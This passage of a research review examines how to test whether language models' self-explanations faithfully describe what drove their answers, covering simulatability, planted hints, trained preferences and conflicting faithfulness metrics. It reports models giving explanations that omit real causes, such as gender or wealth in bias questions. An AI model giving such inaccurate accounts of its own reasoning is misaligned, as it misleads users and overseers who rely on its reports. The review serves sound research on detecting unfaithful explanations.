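One argument against grading by agreement is that it assumes a single ideal ranking for each decision. A ranking may capture only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings could be equally faithful. For example, if two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, it isn't clear which word should rank higher. Good algorithms can therefore disagree and get low grades as a result.

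The rankings can also differ in ways that hardly matter. For one film review in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a follow-up by the same authors, the methods' rankings have an average correlation of only .01, although their heatmaps highlight roughly the same words. Kendall's tau counts all pairs of words, including those that barely affect the prediction.

The warning about similar designs applies even more strongly to self-explanations, because the formats share a whole model, not just part of a calculation. The problem with unimportant words applies less, because a self-explanation often names only one or a few words and doesn't rank the rest.

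The argument that many explanations can be faithful also applies here, and it makes agreement weaker evidence, though not worthless. Suppose that a faithful explanation often names some other word, so that the chance of naming a word the model relied on falls from .8 to .5, while the chance of naming a word it didn't rely on stays at .3. Three independent explanations that all name the same word then raise the probability that the model relied on it from .50 to .82, instead of to .95. Disagreement is weakened even more as evidence. A single explanation that omits the word now lowers the probability from .50 to .42, instead of to .22.

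Similarity between two rankings is evidence of faithfulness whenever faithful explanations are more likely to produce it than unfaithful ones. Neely and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that, without a known correct explanation, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. In practice, though, nobody knows these probabilities for a self-explanation, and they can't be worked out from the agreement itself.

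The advice on what to do instead changed between the two papers. The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests of each algorithm's quality. The 2022 paper suggests that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. The earlier advice is much safer for self-explanations, because a check against human intuition measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

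## What evidence from outside the self-explanations would show validity?

A model can give equally consistent self-explanations whether it reports its actual reasons or repeats an assumption about them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to measure what influenced the decision without relying on the model's own account. The researcher can do this by experimenting on the model or by planting a cause of the decision.

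The two invented models with equal agreement between formats show what this adds. Their formats correlate at .60 in both cases, but the trait share is .60 for one model and .10 for the other. Suppose an outside measure also has a trait share of .60 and has nothing except the trait in common with the explanations. Then:

correlation with the outside measure = √(trait share of the format × trait share of the outside measure)

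This gives correlations of √(.60 × .60) = .60 for the model that reports influence and √(.10 × .60) = .24 for the one that repeats an assumption. A noisier outside measure would reduce both correlations by the same factor.

The calculation fails if the outside measure relies on the same assumption as the model, as a person's opinion about which words are important probably would. The perturbation methods that Teofili and colleagues used avoid this problem because they only record how the model's answers change. But even a perfect outside measure can't distinguish self-knowledge from a correct assumption, so researchers also need an outsider's guess as a control, as Nisbett and Wilson recommended.

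### Does an explanation help others predict the model?

If an explanation describes what drove a decision, people who read it should get better at predicting the model's decisions about similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. (Mayne was also the first author of the study of decision boundaries, with a mostly different team.)

In the test, a model classifies a case and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, and predicts how the first model will classify a slightly different case. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

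gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is 1 if explanations remove every error, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they add errors. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so the gain is 9.55/27.5, or about 0.35.

The study covers 18 models from five families, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs come from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the second case in each pair is a real record that differs from the first in at most two features. Earlier tests often used artificial edits, which can produce patients whose details make no medical sense.

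Explanations from every model helped overall, with gains ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions much worse, with a score of −30.4%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. These rates don't show how often an explanation caused the error, because the predictors might have been wrong without it.

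The gain also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly expected a change of answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%, so part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes. The two predictors that were most accurate without explanations had a normalized gain of about a quarter, compared with about a third for the other three.

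Inconsistent answers limit how high the score can go. Even always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would give a gain of only 77.8%, so inconsistency accounts for about a third of the gap between that model's 35.6% and a perfect score.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that self-explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. The size of the benefit depended strongly on how the researchers constructed those questions.

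### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation could help a predictor simply because it states sensible reasons for the answer. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, using only predictors from neither family. The table shows the normalized gains for the top three models in each family, with 95% intervals for the difference.

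| Model family | Own explanation | Other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

A model's own explanations predicted better than other models' explanations in all five families, probably not by chance. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, and using a model's own explanation instead of another model's added only about one correct prediction in a hundred. Most of the predictive value therefore fits the common-guess account, and a small remainder fits the real-influence account.

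In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. A second case described an employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer to the second case when given its own explanation of the first, but all five got that answer wrong when given Sonnet's explanation.

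Mayne, Kang and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. Some of this information could come from the model's written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning, also had an advantage. The control is limited because the other models were explaining their own decisions, not trying to explain the model in question. An outside observer who had studied that model's past decisions might have matched its explanations.

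In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on experiments on itself and, separately, on the same kind of experiments on the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of privileged access. This is fairly strong evidence against these two small models having a large advantage in predicting themselves, but the study tested predictions, not explanations.

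Other results are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues found privileged access in a narrower test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites a study in which Song and colleagues asked models to predict temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

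### Hints that the researcher planted

A researcher can add a cause to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. For example, the researcher might add the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B but its explanation leaves out the professor, the explanation is unfaithful. The hint is useful because general knowledge of the subject alone would not lead the model to mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models in 2025.

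The test works only if models follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore them and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good results with hints may not carry over to other causes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a training method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions.

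Karvonen and colleagues used a version that asks the model directly whether its answer would change without the hint. They included cases where the hint supported the answer the model would have given anyway, so a model can't pass by always saying the hint changed its answer. Training on the effects of ordinary edits improved these self-reports, even though none of the training examples were designed for this test. But the trained models only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider. When a hint points to an implausible answer and the model gives that answer, an outsider can easily guess that the hint caused it.

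### Preferences that nobody could guess

Random preferences remove this problem. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences by training them on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth's choice of a flat. They then presented new choices and calculated from the answers how heavily the models weighted each attribute. They asked the models to report these weights in separate sessions, so the models couldn't infer them from their earlier choices.

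Training on correct reports for half of the characters made the reports for the other half more accurate. Their correlation with the learned weights rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o mini. The training also improved reports about new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports for those characters.

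Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models and tracked the reports during training. Before training, all but the smallest model reported more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the models used common sense both to choose and to report. As training replaced the models' ordinary preferences with random ones, their choices changed but their reports did not keep up.

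| Qwen3-32B during training | Match between choices and assigned weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | .82 | .25 |
| Late checkpoint | .92 | .83 |

At the early checkpoint, the model's reports became inaccurate once its decisions became unusual, as the common-guess account predicts. By the late checkpoint, the model had learned to report its unusual preferences without any training on reports, which that account cannot explain. Smaller models never learned to do this, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

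These experiments provide a known answer, which is rare, but only for a simple kind of decision in which each preference is a fixed weighted sum of five attributes. In a film review, by contrast, the influence of "superb" can depend on the "but" before it.

### Changing one concept at a time

Researchers can also measure influences on a model's answers that they did not introduce themselves. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

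To test this systematically, Matton and colleagues have another model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one concept is different or missing. The model under test answers every version 50 times. For each changed version:

effect = sum over answers of [new probability × log(new probability / old probability)]

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the answers are unaffected. In the nursing example, with natural logarithms, it is .70 × log(.70/.26) + .30 × log(.30/.74) = .42. Matton and colleagues average the effect over all changed versions of a concept. They define faithfulness as the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between this average and the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

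They applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average correlations with 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .75 (.42 to 1.00) | .50 (.18 to .77) |
| GPT-4o | .56 (.24 to .86) | .34 (.05 to .65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .62 (.28 to .91) | .30 (.01 to .59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the three models, which are now old, but the pattern behind the averages is more informative. On the social bias questions, the GPT models' explanations consistently mentioned what people were doing and omitted their social identity, regardless of how much each had affected the answer. A stock assumption about which reasons are acceptable would produce the same pattern. All three models looked faithful about details such as time and place, but those details rarely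 matter, so a model could also correctly omit them by guessing.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, explaining that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The explanations never cited wealth as an influence, although its effect was .64, but always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of .03. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model refuse to answer when a question mentions social identities, and that the explanations hide this.

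If all three explanation formats had cited the men's tasks, they would have agreed on the wrong cause, and this method would have exposed the error. But changing one concept at a time misses a cause when another is enough to produce the same answer, as with "superb" and "brilliant" in the review with two words of praise. GPT-4o also sometimes makes mistakes when it edits the questions. And because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, the method assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. This reduces the noise but pulls unusual effects towards the average, and unusual effects are the best test of whether a model is guessing.

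### Do the answer and the explanation rely on the same words?

Another approach measures which words in a question led to the answer and which led to the explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* for more than 85,000 decisions by two Llama models on multiple-choice questions, with five explanations per decision. They scored the words separately with LIME and with Layer Integrated Gradients, which calculates influence from a model's internal numbers. They correlated the ranking of words for the answer with the ranking for the explanation.

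The average correlations were .11 to .22 with LIME and .39 to .46 with Layer Integrated Gradients, depending on the model and dataset. The explanations therefore look weakly consistent with the decisions when scored with LIME, but moderately consistent when scored with Layer Integrated Gradients. The two methods also chose the same explanation as the best of five only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

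Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations with higher correlations. On one dataset, for example, this raised the larger model's average correlation with LIME from .18 to .21. But improvements on one scoring method mostly did not carry over to the other. In multitrait-multimethod terms, much of the improvement reflects the method rather than the trait.

More basically, the comparison ignores what the explanation claims. Suppose a model explains its verdict on the film review by saying that "superb" made no difference. The word would still strongly influence the explanation, because the model had to refer to it. If "superb" did affect the verdict, the explanation could score well despite being wrong.

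### What can internal measurements confirm?

Measurements of a model's internal activity are less like self-explanations than answers to any further prompt could be. They are a good outside check only if they reliably identify the causes of the model's behavior, and as of late 2026 they often don't.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on behaviour whose causes they had established by experiment. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The tools had to help Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether edits like this would change the studied model's behaviour.

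The first tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates internal states into written descriptions. The second answers questions about internal activity, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into many separate features with short labels. None of them improved the predictions, including when the predictors came from two other companies. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. The same kinds of tools had helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into models, so they may detect an unusual concept more easily than an ordinary cause.

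Internal measurements are more dependable when researchers know exactly what to look for. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked the models whether anything had happened. The models' answers were no better than random guessing. Simple classifiers that read the same activity detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. The information was therefore present in the models' activity but missing from their reports. However, detecting an artificial disturbance is a different task from explaining a decision, and a model trained to detect such disturbances did so almost perfectly.

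Even when a model's report matches an internal measurement, the model may have worked out the answer from the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activity. On one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a simple classifier was right 57% using only two names from each input and none of Gemma's later processing. Comparisons between self-explanations and internal measurements therefore need the same kind of outsider control as the other tests.

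The most direct internal test of the two accounts is whether the decision and the report have a common cause inside the model. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models on random preferences. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was .34 for the accurate models and .08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect.

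This test doesn't require anyone to read the report, so a report can't score well just by sounding plausible. But the two groups' scores overlap, and the method can't yet reliably classify a single model, let alone a single explanation. Some accurate models had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right reasons without using the process that made the decision.

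## Do the tests of faithfulness agree with one another?

An outside test is also a measurement, and a poor test can make a good explanation look bad. The explanations from the model that mostly repeats an assumption had a trait share of .10, and they correlated at only .24 with an outside test whose trait share was .60. If the shares were swapped, so that the explanations had .60 and the test had .10, the correlation would still be √(.60 × .10) = .24. A researcher who finds .24 therefore can't tell whether the explanations or the test is at fault.

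Comparing several tests is one way to find out. If they all measure faithfulness, they should mostly agree.

### Scoring the same picture in different ways

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared tests of faithfulness for explanations of images. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They then used four methods to produce saliency maps, which score how relevant each pixel was to the network's answer. They made a fifth set of maps with edge detection, a standard filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

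The statistics come from psychological testing. The network corresponds to the person taking the tests, each method of making maps to one test in a battery, each photograph to a rater who administers the whole battery, and the faithfulness test to the scoring scheme.

They compared three schemes for scoring maps of pixel relevance. The first changes the pixels a map rates most relevant and averages the fall in the network's confidence, which should be large if the map is accurate. The second starts with the least relevant pixels, so the fall should be small if the map is accurate. The third changes single pixels and correlates each fall in confidence with the relevance the map gives that pixel.

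To find out whether a scheme ranks the methods in the same order on every photograph, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The measure of agreement is 1 if the ranking of methods never changes from photograph to photograph, and 0 if the rankings are no more alike than chance would make them. Researchers often regard values below .65 as unreliable. The highest value here was .48 and the lowest .04. These low values don't prove that the tests are unreliable, because one method may really be better for some photographs and another for others.

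The correlations between the schemes are harder to excuse. The ranges below cover the five sources of maps.

| Pair of schemes | Correlation across photographs | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels, most relevant first | .00 to .34 | positive |
| Single pixels, least relevant first | −.22 to −.09 | negative |
| Most relevant first, least relevant first | .11 to .77 | negative |
| Most relevant first, with random colours and with the average colour | .57 to .77 | positive |

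The expected directions assume that Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw scores, on which a low number is good only for the least-relevant-first scheme. If so, every correlation in the third row has the wrong sign, and maps that did well on one scheme tended to do badly on the other. The photographs are a likely cause. If the network is very sensitive to any change in a given photograph, its confidence will fall a lot whichever pixels the researcher changes.

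The least-relevant-first scheme also gave its best score to edge detection, which never uses the network and so can't describe how it works. Edge maps mark large areas of plain colour as irrelevant, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information that the network depends on. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, so their results show only that such tests can fail.

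### Two verdicts on the same written explanation

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found a similar problem with explanations in ordinary sentences. They applied two tests to explanations that four models wrote on six datasets. The first, LExT, averages three scores.

| Part of LExT | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Writes at least five questions based on its explanation, then judges whether the explanation answers each | Share of questions it judges answerable |
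| Counterfactual stability | Rewrites the explanation to support another answer, then answers the original question with the new explanation in view | 1 if its answer changes, otherwise 0 |
| Contextual faithfulness | Names five important words, then answers with all five removed and with each removed in turn | 0 if it still answers without all five; otherwise the share of single removals after which it reports too little information |

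The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if its average reached the top quarter for that model and dataset.

The second test adapts the self-consistency check. The model edits its explanation just enough to support a specific different answer. In a new session, it answers the question with the edited explanation in the prompt. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model now gives that answer.

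The table shows how often the two verdicts conflicted on ECQA, a set of 310 multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model | Conflicting verdicts | Faithful only by LExT | Faithful only by the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 158 (51.0%) | 95 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 168 (54.2%) | 131 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 162 (52.3%) | 117 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 111 (35.8%) | 74 | 37 |
| Average | 150 (48.3%) | 104 | 46 |

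Across all six datasets, the average rate was 50.4%. Which test passed more explanations depended on the dataset. On school mathematics problems, an average of 119 explanations passed only LExT and 10 passed only the second test, while on questions about causation the figures were 32 and 70.

Some of the conflict on ECQA arises because LExT is easier to pass there. LExT passed 58 more explanations than the second test on average, so at least 58 of the 150 conflicts would remain even if both tests ranked the explanations identically. The "top quarter" cut-off can also pass more than a quarter of the explanations. For Llama 70B, 131 explanations, or 42% of the total, passed only LExT, so the top quarter must include many tied scores.

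But a difference in strictness explains only part of the disagreement. The published counts also limit the correlation between the two sets of verdicts to at most about .01 for GPT-4o mini and both Llama models, and about .30 for Mistral, however the agreements divide between joint passes and joint failures. So for explanations by the first three models on ECQA, we can learn practically nothing useful about one verdict from the other.

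Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating such disagreement as measurement uncertainty. Random error probably contributes, since they ran the models at default settings, which normally leave some randomness in the answers. However, the tests also measure different things. An entirely false explanation could get full marks for question answering, because the questions come from the explanation itself. Both tests also alter the explanation and leave the question unchanged, so they mainly show whether a model follows an explanation it is given, rather than whether that explanation describes how it first reached its answer.

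The choice of test can matter in practice. Dhaini and colleagues took the explanations that scored highest for faithfulness and used them as worked examples in prompts. On the mathematics problems, choosing examples by LExT raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points over random choice. Choosing them by the second test made almost no difference on average but lowered Mistral's accuracy by 40.5 points.

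### How wordiness changes the score

Even two scores computed from the same experiment can conflict. Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test in which the researcher inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. If the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted word. The original score is the share of these answer-changing words that the explanations mention, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire input as its explanation every time.

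A later version closes this loophole by correlating whether the explanation mentions the inserted word with how much the word changed the model's probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions across many models and prompts in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. The original score accounted for 9% of the variation in the later one. A simpler correlation, which uses only whether the answer changed, accounted for 92%.

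The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the inserted words change the model's answer. On ComVE, where a model has to say which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. The correlation therefore heavily penalizes long explanations, since almost every inserted word they could mention left the answer unchanged. The table applies the simpler correlation to invented rates.

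| | Concise explanations | Wordy explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mention inserted words that changed the answer | 30% | 80% |
| Mention inserted words that did not | 5% | 40% |
| Correlation if 1.4% of insertions change the answer | .13 | .10 |
| Correlation if 50% do | .33 | .41 |

The concise explanations score better in one case and the wordy ones in the other, although the only difference is which words the researcher chose to insert.

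Siegel and colleagues propose a score that avoids this. They ask for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot the two mention rates for each. The score is the area under the curve, which is .5 for explanations that give no information about which words mattered and 1 for perfect ones. A model that could write both kinds of explanation in the table would score .74, no matter how rarely the insertions mattered.

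Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better on every score they tried. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no trend with size, but they compared tests on far fewer models and only 100 examples per task. Siegel and colleagues caution that high scores on common-sense tasks could come from human-like guesses that happen to be right, so a better score does not rule out the common-guess account.

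### Testing the tests on a known answer

When tests of faithfulness disagree, either at least one test is flawed or the tests measure different things. The disagreement alone doesn't show which test to trust, and to find that out, a researcher needs explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs. For example, one copy is taught that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

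The researchers then run a faithfulness test on the first copy with both explanations. The test succeeds if it scores the faithful explanation higher. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which it succeeds, and random choice would give .5. In the main experiment, the researchers put the false facts in the prompt and supplied the explanations, so they did not have to rely on the model to mention its altered belief.

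They examined seven tests with two models on four tasks. The table gives the diagnosticity for simple facts like the one about Rihanna. Several tests alter the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. CC-SHAP, designed by Parcalabescu and Frank, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
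|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | .554 | .540 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | .559 | .598 |
| Paraphrase the chain of thought | .561 | .563 |
| Add mistakes to it | .493 | .405 |
| Cut it short | .752 | .416 |
| Replace it with dots | .824 | .280 |
| Simulatability | .013 | .077 |
| Insert words into the input | .000 | .000 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots looks like an excellent test for Qwen, but for Gemma it favoured the wrong explanation most of the time. No test did significantly better than .5 for both models on all four tasks. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above .5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but significantly so in only five. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than chance.

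The scores near zero are weaker evidence against the tests than they seem. A tie counts as a failure, and a test that returns only "pass" or "fail" often gives both explanations the same verdict. When Zaman and Srivastava used only pass-or-fail verdicts for the dots test, Qwen's score fell from .824 to .008.

This version of simulatability makes ties very likely, because it measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, and both explanations point to "no". The simulatability gain discussed earlier could separate them because it uses a second case. If the second question is whether Rihanna is a lawyer, a predictor should expect different answers from the two copies.

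The method also depends on the model adopting the false beliefs. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model predicted the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between countries and their capitals. The highest score in the main experiment, .939 for CC-SHAP with Gemma, came from the analogy task, so it deserves little weight.

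The seven tests do not include the self-consistency check that Madsen and colleagues used for lists, redactions and counterfactuals. The same approach could test that check if the researcher made the model rely on a particular word instead of planting a false belief.

### Is consistency all that these tests measure?

Parcalabescu and Frank's more basic objection is that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model might use different parts of its network to answer and to explain and still give consistent outputs, or use the same parts for both and contradict itself. They say that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency, although they consider it a step closer to the model's workings.

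Their comparison of tests on 11 models supports the objection. On one task, scores for Llama 2 7B ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 100% when they paraphrased its chain of thought and 0% when they replaced it with dots. It got both scores because it hardly ever changed its answer, whatever they did to the reasoning, and the paraphrase test counts an unchanged answer as a pass while the dots test counts it as a failure.

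The best reply to the objection is that some explanations contain claims about inputs and outputs, which experiments can test directly. For example, an experiment can show whether a model's verdict would change without the word "superb", and this doesn't require looking inside the model. The objection does hold for claims about internal steps, such as the claim that the model weighed the acting against the plot. It also holds for whether an explanation came from access to the model's reasons or was a guess.

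Parcalabescu and Frank also overstate the case when they call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, at least if self-consistency is measured by passing these tests. An explanation can name a real influence and still fail, as when it lists only one of the two words of praise in the review. Siegel and colleagues note the same limit for tests that insert words.

### Do the tests rest on false assumptions?

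Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations because the tests rely on three assumptions that language models violate. Jacovi and Goldberg identified these assumptions in 2020, before chat models were common.

One assumption behind tests of faithfulness is that two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers to an identical request, so a single run proves little. A second assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly, but removing a comma can change an answer. A third is that each part of an input contributes independently to the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, even after the researcher removes all the relevant words.

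A researcher can measure most of these effects and allow for them. Suppose masking the words a model lists changes its verdict on 40% of reviews, while masking the same number of random words changes it on 15% and asking again changes it on 5%. The listed words then affect the verdict more than randomness or masking itself can explain. For a similar reason, Matton and colleagues had each model answer every version of a question 50 times. The experiment with Rihanna doesn't need the first assumption, because its two copies are designed to give the same answer for different reasons.

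Words that work together are harder to test. A researcher can mask combinations of words, but ten words have 1,023 possible combinations, and testing them all soon becomes impractical as the number of words grows.

Herrewijnen and colleagues ask researchers to account for these sources of variation, and propose paying more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions. But they hold that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe, so their proposal still requires a way to detect one.

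### What a disagreement leaves standing

When two tests conflict, both results still hold. Suppose the model says its "positive" verdict on the film review depended on the word "superb", and masking that word changes the verdict to "unknown". In a separate test, the researcher inserts "supposedly" before "superb", and the verdict becomes negative, but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word. The model was right that its first verdict needed "superb", and it left out a cause of its second. The only doubt is whether to call its explanations "faithful" in general.

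A claim that depends on such a general label is much less secure. If one test ranks one model's explanations above another's, a different test may reverse the order, as happened with the saliency maps. Some conflicts also come from different definitions of faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation describes the causes of an answer from whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Cutting a chain of thought short tests only the second, so a poor result is little evidence about a list of words written after the verdict.

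This problem affects the experiments with random preferences less, because the researchers compared the models' reports directly with the weights behind their choices, so they did not need a general faithfulness score.

A low correlation with an outside test, such as .24, may reflect a problem with the test rather than the explanations. Before faulting the explanations, a researcher should check whether the test can detect a cause deliberately planted in a model.
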